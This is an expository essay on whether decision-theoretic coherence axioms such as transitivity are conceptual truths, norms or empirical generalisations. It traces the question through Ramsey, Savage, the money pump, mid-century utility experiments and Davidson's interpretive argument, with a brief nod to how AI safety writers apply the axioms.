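# Are coherence axioms for AI agents conceptual truths or empirical generalisations?

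## The axioms and three ways of reading them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together. Its standard versions start from a short list of conditions on preferences, called the coherence axioms. The best known is transitivity, which requires an agent that ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa to rank tea above cocoa. Economists use the axioms to model consumers, philosophers use them to set out the conditions a person must meet to be rational, and since about 2007 writers on AI safety have used them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

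Those predictions depend on what sort of truth an axiom is. Transitivity may be part of what "prefers" means, as it is part of what "taller than" means, in which case we only need to check whether a given machine has preferences at all. Or it may be a regularity in how people and some machines happen to work, and the next machine could be an exception. The question is about as old as the axioms. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed an early set in 1926.

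### Options and preference relations

An option is anything an agent can choose or rank: an outcome, an action, or a lottery that yields different outcomes with fixed probabilities. The basic relation between options is weak preference. Write X ≽ Y when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Any two options then stand in one of four relations:

- strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not;
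- strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X: Y ≽ X holds and X ≽ Y does not;
- indifference, written X ∼ Y: both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X hold;
- a preferential gap: neither holds.

Gaps in preference are easy to confuse with indifference. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes a lifelong resident of Germany who has never asked herself whether she would rather live in Nebraska or Wyoming, and has no preference. She also cites Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either care for his sick mother or join the French Resistance. Even after long thought, he may rank neither option at least as high as the other. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. If he were indifferent and his preferences were transitive, the offer of a slightly warmer coat with the Resistance would make him prefer to join. If he has a gap, he may still have no preference after the coat is offered.

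Some properties follow from these definitions alone. For example, nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X, because X ≻ Y includes the denial of Y ≽ X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists this asymmetry among the properties that philosophers usually count as part of the meaning of strict preference. The axioms don't follow from the definitions, which allow a gap, or a cycle in which A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

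### The four axioms

*Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.* A commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, likes the train at least as much as driving.

*Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.* An agent that satisfies this axiom has no preferential gaps, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A saver can usually compare two similar bank accounts in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) finds the axiom plausible for similar options such as investment portfolios, but doubts it for a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a rational agent's gaps can be filled without violating the other requirements.

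The remaining two axioms concern lotteries. Let pX + (1−p)Z stand for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

*Independence: for any X, Y and Z, and any p above 0 and up to 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.* Mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing doesn't change their ranking. Someone who would rather win a bicycle than a radio would also rather hold a raffle ticket for the bicycle than a ticket with the same chance of winning the radio. The axiom needs both directions of the "if and only if". If the condition ran only from the plain options to the lotteries, a person could satisfy all four axioms and still have a ranking that no assignment of utilities fits. For example, they could strictly prefer getting the bicycle for certain to everything else, yet be indifferent between a 99 per cent chance of it and no chance.

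Independence is also the axiom whose violations are most famous. The economist Maurice Allais introduced an example in the early 1950s, which the encyclopedia retells with its own figures. A drum holds 100 tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. They then choose between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. This violates independence, because the two choices differ only in 66 tickets that pay the same whichever option a person picks, $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so the ranking should be the same in both.

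The *continuity* axiom requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then Y ∼ pX + (1−p)Z for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain, perhaps one with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. Critics object that no chance of death is worth accepting for $10. The encyclopedia's reply is that the same people would cross a street for a $10 bill, despite a tiny risk that a car kills them.

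### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then some numerical function describes them. The standard example comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that for any lotteries L and M

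L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the sum p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … over the outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on that L yields with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit: if u works, so does au + b for any positive a. For the traveller, if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has ¾. On a scale that runs from 1 to 5 it has 4.

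This is a theorem, and no experiment bears on it. The proof doesn't establish whether any person, firm or machine satisfies the four axioms. An agent with a single gap in her preferences fails the axioms, but she isn't a counterexample, because the "only if" half of the theorem implies that no such u exists for her. If an agent does satisfy the axioms, the theorem establishes that her preferences fit the description, but it leaves open whether anything in her head computes u.

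Thoma notes that an observer who uses such theorems to infer someone's beliefs and desires from her behaviour must also assume that her choices mostly reflect her preferences, that she mostly obeys the axioms, and that the probabilities and utilities in the representation match what she actually believes and wants. So anyone who uses the theorem to argue that some AI system will maximise expected utility also needs the premise that the system's preferences satisfy the axioms. The kind of support that premise needs depends on how one reads it.

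### One sentence, three readings

Three people can all assert that preferences are transitive and mean claims that call for quite different defences.

On the conceptual reading, transitivity is part of what preference is, just as asymmetry is. If someone reports that Mary prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three attributions is wrong. Donald Davidson defended a view of this kind about preference, and John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". Apparently intransitive choices can't refute the conceptual reading, however many there are, because its defenders can respond to each one by withdrawing an attribution. A counterexample would have to be a case, real or imagined, in which all three attributions are plainly right and "prefers" still makes sense. But because transitivity on this reading is compatible with any behaviour, it predicts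 what a system will do only when combined with the claim that the system has preferences and an account of how those preferences lead to choices.

On the normative reading, preferences rationally ought to be transitive, whether or not anyone's are. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, reads the axiom this way, expressly denies that it is an empirical assumption, and argues that it is false as a universal norm. A counterexample to the norm has to be someone who has cyclic preferences and is making no mistake, because cyclic preferences alone are no more evidence against the norm than errors in addition are evidence against arithmetic.

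Baumann's candidate is Fred, who wants lunch. Pizza costs $2, spaghetti $4 and saltimbocca $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to Fred, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti for the better food. A difference of $4 does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann assigns each $2 step up a gain of 0.3 in taste and a loss of 0.001 in money, for a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199. Fred follows the same rule in every comparison, and his preferences form a cycle as a result.

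The figures show that a cycle need not come from confusion or a change of mind. It is harder to say whether Fred is rational. His taste scores add up, since two steps of 0.3 make 0.6, but his money scores don't. Two steps of $2 subtract 0.002 in total, while a single step of $4 subtracts 0.799. A defender of the norm will say that this mismatch is his mistake, and may add the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to Fred, that leaves him with a sure and avoidable loss. Baumann replies that Fred cannot do better and so has no obligation to. But Fred could settle on one value for each sum of money, which would remove the cycle.

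Baumann is less tolerant of Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Baumann sees no good reason to doubt that Kurt has preferences, and thinks some kind of irrationality best explains the cycle. Yet he also suggests that transitivity is part of the concept of preference when only one criterion is involved. This is the conceptual reading, restricted to simple cases. It is hard to reconcile with the charge of irrationality, because if transitivity were part of the concept, Kurt could not have the three preferences that are supposed to make him irrational.

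On the empirical reading, an axiom is a generalisation about the states or dispositions of real systems, and is probable at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes a field that studies such claims. It looks for regularities in the choices people are disposed to make, and leaves the choices they ought to make to normative theory. A counterexample to transitivity is an actual agent with intransitive preferences, whether or not she is at fault. (If the claim is only that most preferences are transitive, a critic needs a high enough rate of failures.) In an old example, there are 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste one grain may be indifferent between every pair of neighbouring cups and still strictly prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. This happens because her sense of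 taste is limited, and a drinker with a finer one would behave differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, cases like this can show that actual human beings have such preferences, but it does not follow that an ideally rational agent would.

The conceptual reading is also called "logical", and the empirical one "psychological". The labels reflect how one would find out whether the axiom holds. Preference logic, founded by Sören Halldén, Georg Henrik von Wright and others (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preference Logic*, 2025), studies the formal properties of preference much as other logics study "and" or "necessarily". On the conceptual reading, transitivity is one of these properties, and analysis can establish whether it holds. On the empirical reading, one has to observe minds and behaviour, as psychologists do. The label "logical" can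 mislead, because a logician can write down a system with or without transitivity, and choosing a system does not decide which one fits the word "prefers".

### Three things that "preference" can name

The word "preference" is also ambiguous. It can mean a comparative judgement, the agent's view that one option is better or more worth choosing than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists use the word this way and take the judgement to explain the choice. It can also mean a disposition to choose, which is what the agent would take if X and Y were both on offer. Or it can mean a pattern in the agent's actual choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. On the simplest definition of this type, X ≽ Y if and only if the agent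 has chosen X from some set that also contained Y.

The two sides of the wider dispute are usually called behaviourism and mentalism, as in Dietrich and List's (2012) *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Behaviourists hold that preferences merely redescribe what people do. Mentalists, including Dietrich and List, hold that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons, and help explain what people do. Dispositions don't fit neatly into either view, because an agent can have a disposition that never shows in her behaviour, and she can have one without having judged anything.

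Whether completeness holds depends on what we mean by "preference". If preferences are judgements, gaps are common, as with Nebraska and Wyoming. If they are patterns in choice, and the agent must always take something, completeness holds automatically over every pair on offer, and there is no difference between a gap and indifference. Thoma points out that this difference is also lost if preferences are dispositions to choose. She adds that some comparisons then make no sense, such as one between an orange and an apple-when-the-alternative-is-a-banana, because nobody could face that choice.

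### One record of choices

Suppose a diner chooses between two dishes on each of three evenings. She takes A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. The table shows what each reading implies about her, for each sense of "preference".

| Sense of "preference" | Conceptual reading | Normative reading | Empirical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative judgement | She did not hold all three judgements at once. At least one choice came from a slip, a change of mind, or a feature of the meal that the letters omit. | If the choices express judgements she still holds, she ought to revise at least one. If one was a slip, her judgements may be in order. | Indirect evidence of a cycle. An observer should also ask her what she thinks of the dishes. |
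| Disposition to choose | If she has three stable dispositions of this kind, they do not amount to preferences among A, B and C. | If the dispositions are stable, she ought to change them. Three evenings do not show that they are. | A small sample. If each choice recurs in most repeated trials, she is a counterexample. |
| Pattern in actual choices | Hard to maintain, since the cycle is in the record and there is no hidden preference to appeal to. | The three choices together are at fault, whatever caused them. | The record is itself a counterexample, for this diner on these evenings. |

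In the bottom left cell, the only good reply left to a defender of the conceptual reading is to count the options differently. As Thoma describes, treating "A offered against B" and "A offered against C" as two options turns the cycle into a line with a different option at each end. But if options can always be recounted this way, no record of choices could violate transitivity, so the axiom would not limit what anyone chooses.

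On the readings in the upper two rows, an observer needs a bridge assumption to infer a judgement or a disposition from the record. This is a premise that links preferences to observed choices, for example that the diner never picks a dish she disprefers. Someone who defines preference as a pattern in choices doesn't need a bridge assumption, but can't draw any conclusion about Thursday's choice, because a pattern in three past choices implies nothing about the fourth.

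Which rows apply to a machine is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences attributes mental preferences to humans and perhaps to higher animals. It groups machines with plants and institutions, for which one can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choice. On that view, the top row would not apply to AI systems. But the entry also allows people's answers when asked what they prefer to be treated either as introspective reports or as choice behaviour, like reaching for a dish. If treated as choice behaviour, a chatbot's stated ranking could count as evidence even if there is no judgement behind it.

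## Consistency laws put to the test, 1926 to 1957

### Ramsey's axioms and his psychology

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it appeared in 1931, a year after his death. He wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. The usual way was to find the odds at which the person would bet on it. Ramsey thought this inexact, because extra money is worth less to people the more they have, and because some people like betting and others don't, so he started from preferences instead.

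Suppose a woman prefers cake to bread and doesn't care in itself whether some proposition p is true. If she is indifferent between getting cake if p is true and bread if it is false, and getting bread if p is true and cake if it is false, she must think p as likely as not. An observer can then use bets on p to measure how much more she values one option than another, and use those values to work out her other beliefs. For example, suppose she values an outdoor picnic at 10 if the day is dry and 2 if it is wet, and an indoor picnic at 4 either way. If she is indifferent between the two picnics, her degree of belief b in a dry day satisfies 10b + 2(1 − b) = 4, so b is ¼.

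Ramsey relied here on two claims. The first, a psychological one, is that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want. He granted that most psychologists had given this theory up and that it didn't fit all the facts, but he thought it a useful approximation, like Newtonian mechanics, which physicists also know to be false. The second is that the axioms, including transitivity, and the laws of probability he derived with their help are laws of consistency and an extension of formal logic. Someone who broke them would choose differently depending on how the options were presented, and a cunning bettor could arrange a set of bets on which she lost whatever happened.

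This is closest to the normative reading, since people can be inconsistent in their preferences just as they can in their beliefs. But a defender of the conceptual reading could point out that Ramsey's definition assigns no degrees of belief to a person whose preferences break the axioms, so satisfying the axioms is a condition for having degrees of belief in his sense. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey moved further from psychology and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

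### Samuelson's data and Savage's rules

Economists used similar conditions without Ramsey's psychology. In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, and added the condition that a shopper who buys bundle X when she could have afforded bundle Y doesn't buy Y when she can afford X. Suppose bread and apples both cost $1, and she spends $10 on six loaves and four apples, although four loaves and six apples would have cost the same. A week later apples cost $2, and she buys four loaves and six apples for $16. She could have bought her earlier basket for $14, so her purchases violate the condition. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases, so that it also rules out cycles. Both versions are restrictions on price and quantity data, which can violate them. To infer that the shopper is inconsistent, we also need to assume that her tastes didn't change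 during the week.

The statistician Leonard Savage used his axioms mainly as rules for himself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he compared them to logic and wrote that he would use them to check his own decisions for consistency. When he first met Allais's pair of choices, he gave the popular answers, which violate independence. He then set out the hundred tickets in a table, decided that he had made a mistake, and changed his answer to the second choice. On the empirical reading, his original answers would instead have been a small piece of evidence against independence.

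Yet six years earlier Savage and the economist Milton Friedman had treated expected utility as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, gives an example of the test they had in mind. Let $500 have utility 0 and $1,000 utility 1. A man is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of $1,000 and otherwise $500, so $600 has utility 0.6 for him. He is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 20 per cent chance of $10,000 and otherwise $500, so $10,000 has utility 5. A 12 per cent chance of $10,000, and otherwise $500, therefore has expected utility 0.6. If he isn't indifferent between that gamble and $600, he doesn't maximise expected utility. Savage could consistently hold both views of the axioms, but such a test could refute only the hypothesis.

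### The cyclic money pump

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, also separated the two uses, and began with the norm. On their definition, a ranking of a set of options is rational only if strict preference and indifference are both transitive, and exactly one of X ≻ Y, Y ≻ X and X ∼ Y holds for any two options in the set. They tested the first condition on a certain Mr S., to whom a department head offers three jobs:

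- a: full professor at $5,000;
- b: associate professor at $5,500;
- c: assistant professor at $6,000.

Mr S. prefers a to b and b to c, because each time the higher rank outweighs $500. He prefers c to a, because $1,000 outweighs the higher rank. He reasons much as Baumann's Fred does about lunch. The department head, who knows all this, then offers him trades.

1. Mr S. has c. He prefers b, so he pays $25 to exchange c for b.
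2. He prefers a to b, so he pays another $25 and gets a.
3. The department head now recalls that Mr S. would rather have c than a, and can arrange that too. At the same price, Mr S. is back with c and has paid $75.

His loss is certain, since no chance event is involved, and he could have avoided it by refusing the first trade and keeping the job he ends up with. For him to accept every trade, his preferences among the jobs must form a cycle, and he must also prefer b less $25 to c, a less $50 to b less $25, and c less $75 to a less $50. These further preferences are easy to believe when the salaries are $500 apart.

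The idea came from Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Moscati credits the paper with bringing the money pump into decision analysis. Davidson and colleagues used it to support the normative reading. They asked what makes Mr S.'s preferences irrational, so they took for granted that he could have them. On the conceptual reading, which Davidson later defended, Mr S. is much harder to describe. They also didn't offer the pump as evidence that people like Mr S. are rare. Their main argument, which doesn't mention money, is that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, and Mr S. has no such option among the three jobs.

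They defended the transitivity of indifference in a similar way. Someone who is indifferent between neighbouring items in a long series, like the drinker with the thousand cups of coffee, will accept each swap as equal, from the first item to the last. If she also thinks the first is better than the last, her judgements conflict. To be rational, she must allow that at least two neighbouring cups differ in value, even if she can't taste a single grain of sugar.

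Davidson and colleagues were more lenient about completeness. A man may rank taking a wife above taking a mistress, and taking a mistress above buying a yacht, yet find the wife and the yacht incomparable. They concluded that the three options don't belong in one ranking, rather than that the man is irrational. They took the axiom to limit the theory to sets of comparable options. On this approach, a preferential gap can't violate completeness, because the axiom doesn't apply to any set that contains one.

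### Mosteller and Nogee's poker dice

By the time that paper appeared, experimenters had begun to measure utility in the laboratory. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) called *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) perhaps the first such measurement. Frederick Mosteller, a statistician who had taken up experimental psychology, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran pilot sessions at Harvard in early 1948. They ran the full experiment from February to May 1949, with ten undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen.

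Each man received $1 at the start of a session. The experimenters showed him a hand from the game of poker dice, such as 66431, and told him the odds of beating it. He could refuse the bet, or roll five dice and win a stated sum if he beat the hand and lose 5 cents if he didn't. For each hand, the experimenters varied the prize until he accepted the bet half the time, and they counted him as indifferent at that prize. They set the utility of refusing at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. Suppose a man is indifferent when he has a one-in-six chance of winning 25 cents. Then ⅙u(25¢) − ⅚ = 0, so 25 cents has utility 5 for him. Someone who values every cent equally would be indifferent at exactly this prize. The students tended to be more cautious than such a person, and the guardsmen more willing to take risks.

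Mosteller and Nogee found utility curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. They then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets. Moscati quotes their verdict that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped" but went in the right direction, and that it was "not unreasonable" to think of people as maximising expected utility.

How far this supports the axioms depends on what the experiment assumed. The men often accepted a bet on one occasion and refused it on another, which a man with a strict preference shouldn't do under the theory as von Neumann and Morgenstern stated it. Mosteller and Nogee acknowledged that their subjects were less consistent than the theory required, and borrowed a probabilistic definition of preference from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. This changed the bridge assumption, so wavering no longer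 counted as a violation.

They also assumed that a man's felt chance of winning equals the true chance. If the man in the example feels that a one-in-six chance is one in five, his choices imply that 25 cents has utility 4 rather than 5. The data fit both descriptions, and the experiment could not distinguish them. A taste or distaste for gambling would also distort the figures, because almost every choice was between playing and not playing.

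### Dice with nonsense syllables

In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) made these criticisms and designed an experiment to avoid them. They ran it at Stanford in 1954 and published it as a book, *Decision Making*, in 1957. Siegel was a psychologist who had just finished his doctorate, while Suppes (2006) recalls in *Memories of Donald Davidson* that he and Davidson had never run an experiment before. He also recalls that the ideas behind their theory were very much Ramsey's. Davidson and Suppes (1956) reworked the theory for a finite set of options in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, since no experiment can offer infinitely many.

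The subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up for dull work, such as stapling, at $1 an hour. On arrival, each could choose to gamble with two hours' wages instead. As in Ramsey's method, Davidson and colleagues first needed an event that every subject thought as likely to happen as not. Coins didn't work because most subjects favoured one side, so the experimenters used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Every subject was indifferent, to within a cent, about which syllable carried the larger prize.

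They gave a loss of 4 cents utility −1 and a gain of 6 cents utility +1. Then they looked for the loss c that made the subject indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c. Since ½ × 1 + ½u(c) = −1, the loss c has utility −3. In the same way they found amounts with utilities +3, −5 and +5. All the bets were in whole cents, so the method gave a range for each amount. For the first subject, utility −3 lay between a loss of 11 cents and a loss of 10, and utility +3 between gains of 11 and 12.

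The experimenters used further bets to check whether these numbers formed a scale with equal steps in utility. Many economists accepted only utilities that record an order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) see Suppes's originality in his use of utilities to represent differences in preference while still relating them to choices. One of the checks bears directly on transitivity. The experimenters had found the +3 amount by matching a bet on the +3 and −3 amounts with a bet on the +1 and −1 amounts, and the +5 amount by matching a bet on the +5 and −5 amounts with that same ±1 bet. If indifference is transitive, the subject should also be indifferent between the ±3 and ±5 bets, and the experimenters tested whether he was, within the margins of their ranges.

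According to Moscati, they obtained utility curves for fifteen of the nineteen subjects. They retested ten of the fifteen between a few days and several weeks later, and nine had curves very similar to their first ones. The tenth was a foreign student who had some difficulty with the language.

This is fair evidence that some people choose as if they maximised expected utility when offered simple bets for small sums. Davidson and colleagues claimed no more than that. They treated each subject as a separate experiment and did not suggest that most people would choose this way. They had also worked hard to remove anything that might make choices depart from the theory.

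They assumed some of the axioms. Their first hypothesis was that subjects prefer more money to less, which makes strict preference among sums of money transitive and complete. They called it "empirically trivial" and didn't test it systematically. The experiment also couldn't have revealed a preferential gap, because the subject always had to take one of the two bets. Davidson and Marschak (1958) forced a choice in their later experiment too. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, they wrote of the assumption that a subject always chooses one option or the other that "we attempt to make it true by enforcing a choice".

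A second experiment suggests how much the assumption about money had contributed. Early in 1955 Davidson and Suppes offered seven Stanford music students gambles with classical LP records as prizes. Records can't be ranked by amount, as money can, and the students made so many intransitive choices that the experimenters had trouble finding even an order of preference, let alone a scale. Moscati thinks the records probably seemed too much alike. That may be right, but it means that transitivity was in doubt once the prizes had no obvious order.

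### Cycles and changes of mind

Even a clear cycle in the choices of those music students wouldn't have refuted the axiom by itself. Transitivity restricts the preferences a person has at one time, but she makes her choices one after another. Suppose a listener chooses between pairs of records by Bach, Chopin and Mahler at five-minute intervals. Each choice fits three of the six possible strict rankings, so she could choose in a cycle while having a transitive ranking at every choice, if her ranking changed in between.

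| Time | Choice | Rankings that fit, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Bach over Chopin | BCM, BMC, MBC |
| 2.05 | Chopin over Mahler | BCM, CBM, CMB |
| 2.10 | Mahler over Bach | MBC, MCB, CMB |

No ranking appears in all three rows, so nobody with a single strict ranking would make these choices. But BCM appears in the first two. If BCM was the listener's ranking until 2.05, and she then moved Mahler to the top, each of her choices came from a transitive ranking. An observer can explain away any cycle by supposing that the ranking changed between choices, because a single choice between two options always fits some transitive ranking.

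Davidson and colleagues saw that this applied to Mr S. They wrote that if a preference is only a single choice, nobody can establish a man's ranking of more than two options. They thought it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last for a time, with choices as evidence for them. Mr S.'s choices then count as evidence that his ranking is irrational, though Davidson and colleagues would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about a and c after his first two choices. The money pump also depends on his preferences staying the same between trades. If Mr S. changes his mind before each trade, he pays $25 each time for the job he now wants, and he is fickle rather than incoherent.

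The extra assumption that makes transitivity testable is therefore that preferences stay the same over the trials. In their experimental report, Davidson and colleagues said that this condition must hold for anyone to verify the formal theory, though it is not part of the theory. They also said it can be tested. An experimenter can offer the subject the same pair again. Their own subjects almost always repeated their choices within a session. In the pilot study, though, runs of wins or losses had made people optimistic or pessimistic and changed their answers to the same offers, so the experimenters had subjects make several choices before rolling the dice for any of them. Mosteller and Nogee's subjects, who faced harder bets over about four months, wavered much more.

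So the stability assumption is itself empirical, and it held better in some conditions than in others. Repetition can't prove it. If the listener makes the same three choices in each of twenty rounds, she might still have changed her mind at least once in every round, always in time for the right question, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. An experimenter can use a weaker assumption, that her changes of mind don't depend on which pair comes next. Each ranking in the table fits at most two of the three choices, so however often she moves between rankings, the rates at which she makes the three choices can't add up to more than 2, apart from chance variation. If she makes all three choices in every round, the rates add up to 3.

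Indifference is another way to explain a cycle without giving up transitivity. A person who is indifferent between two records may take either, so the listener's three choices also fit indifference among all three records. Davidson and Marschak listed this among the possible responses to inconsistent choices, but warned that it would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". An experimenter can test for indifference by adding a cent to the record the listener rejected. If she still rejects it, she wasn't indifferent, unless a cent is too little for her to care about. Davidson and Marschak also listed treating inconsistencies as the subject's errors, and denying that the subject faced the same options each time, since a dollar now is not the same as a dollar in ten minutes.

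They preferred to allow for wavering in the axioms themselves. Let P(X,Y) be the probability that a person chooses X when she must take X or Y. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(X,Y) and P(Y,Z) are both at least ½, so is P(X,Z). Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same condition, that P(X,Z) be at least as large as the larger of the other two. Suppose a listener chooses Bach over Chopin 80 per cent of the time and Chopin over Mahler 70 per cent. If she chooses Bach over Mahler 60 per cent of the time, she satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one, which requires at least 80 per cent. Amos Tversky later tested the weak condition experimentally. To estimate these probabilities, an experimenter has to repeat each choice many times and assume that the probabilities stay the same from one trial to the next.

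## Davidson's argument that transitivity is part of what preference means

### Choices that became consistent

At the end of his years as an experimenter, Davidson ran a study with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith. Subjects chose between every pair of options from a small set, then faced the same pairs again in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody could remember earlier choices, and the experimenters paid out only at the end so that wins and losses couldn't affect later answers. At first some subjects chose in cycles, but the cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson also pooled each person's choices over all the sessions and assumed that the person preferred whichever option in a pair they had chosen more often. The preferences he inferred this way contained almost no cycles.

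Davidson couldn't construct a formal theory to explain these results, and he gave up experimental psychology. Ramsey's theory describes a person's preferences at one moment, but merely asking people to choose had changed their later choices. Davidson drew a more general lesson in two essays, "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) and "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976). It had been easy to find a consistent pattern in what people did. When someone's inconsistencies fade although he has learned nothing new, we tend to attribute them to slips or inattention. Davidson thought it at least as plausible to assume decision theory and ask how well choices reveal preferences as to assume that choices reveal preferences and ask whether the theory is true.

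He also concluded that his subjects' values had been consistent from the start, but the pooled results are weak evidence for that. If the later sessions were nearly consistent, they could make the totals look consistent even if people had begun with no settled preferences and formed them along the way. Pooling only the early sessions would have been a better check.

### The argument in steps

Davidson's argument starts from how we find out what anyone thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates his approach with a traveller who meets people who point at a passing rabbit and say "Gavagai". To work out what they mean, she has to assume that most of what they believe is true and reasonable by her own standards. Davidson thought that finding out what people prefer is a task of the same kind. One can set out his argument in five steps:

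1. We find out what people prefer by interpreting what they do and say. A single choice is never enough, because it fits many combinations of preferences, beliefs and meanings.
2. An attitude is the attitude it is partly because of its relations to the agent's other attitudes.
3. An interpreter must therefore find a pattern of attitudes that is largely rational by the interpreter's own standards. Where there is no such pattern, there are no preferences or beliefs.
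4. Transitivity is one of these standards.
5. So anyone who has preferences at all has largely transitive ones.

Even a simple choice needs interpreting. If a man points to an apple rather than a pear, and an experimenter records that he chose the apple, she assumes that he believed it was an apple and that he pointed to show his choice. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) illustrates the relations between attitudes with the belief that it is about to rain. It would hardly be that belief if it did not tend to make a person who wanted to stay dry pick up an umbrella.

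A critic might accept that interpreters must look for a rational pattern, but deny that attitudes exist only where there is one. Mentalists could say that an incoherent person has real preferences that nobody can identify. Davidson's answer depends on step 2. If an attitude's relations to other attitudes help make it what it is, then without those relations the attitude itself is missing, not just the evidence for it.

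The conclusion still doesn't quite follow. A person might be largely rational but do badly on one standard. Davidson needed a reason to think that transitivity matters more to preference than other standards of rationality do, and he drew one from the measurement of length.

### The comparison with length

Suppose we compare rods by laying them side by side, and call one longer if it sticks out beyond the other. To measure length, we give each rod a number, with larger numbers for longer rods. We can do this only if "longer than" is transitive. If A were longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, then A's number would have to be larger than itself.

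Suppose that three rods seem to form such a cycle. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson considered three responses. We could decide that "longer than" isn't transitive, but then we would have no use for the concept of length. We could decide that laying rods side by side is a bad test of length, but then it is unclear what we meant by "longer". Or we could decide that the rods weren't rigid. Davidson thought that we don't have to choose one of these answers, or classify transitivity as either a truth of meaning or a truth of fact. He called the axioms of length measurement "partly constitutive" of our idea of rigid physical objects. The axioms still have empirical content when combined with a test of length, because the combination implies that no three rigid rods will ever form a cycle under that test.

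We could respond in the same ways when someone chooses in a cycle. We could give up transitivity, deny that her choices revealed her preferences, or suppose that she changed her mind. If her preferences form a cycle, no assignment of utilities fits them, for the same reason that no assignment of lengths fits the rods.

But a relation can be real even if no scale fits it. In a chess tournament, Ana may beat Ben, Ben may beat Carla, and Carla may beat Ana. No set of ratings puts the winner above the loser in all three games, but each game still has a winner. So the lack of a scale rules out cyclic preferences only if preference is more like the relation "longer than" than the relation "beats". Someone who thinks of a preference as a disposition to choose one of two options may well think it is more like "beats".

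Davidson himself noted in his later essays that length and preference differ, because a single failure of transitivity would make the whole theory of length measurement false, whereas an interpreter need only see people's minds as "more or less coherent". Stiff rods don't form cycles, and if they often did, we would have little use for the idea of length. But we still talk about people's preferences even though people sometimes choose in cycles.

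### How much incoherence the argument allows

The strong version of the conclusion is that nobody ever has cyclic preferences at a single time. The weak version is that anyone may have a few cycles, but nobody's preferences are incoherent on the whole.

In 1974 Davidson seemed to accept the strong version. He wrote that he did not think "we can clearly say what should convince us" that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a without a change of mind. His reason was that we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes. That reason supports only the weak version, because a man with one cyclic set of preferences may have thousands of other attitudes that fit together.

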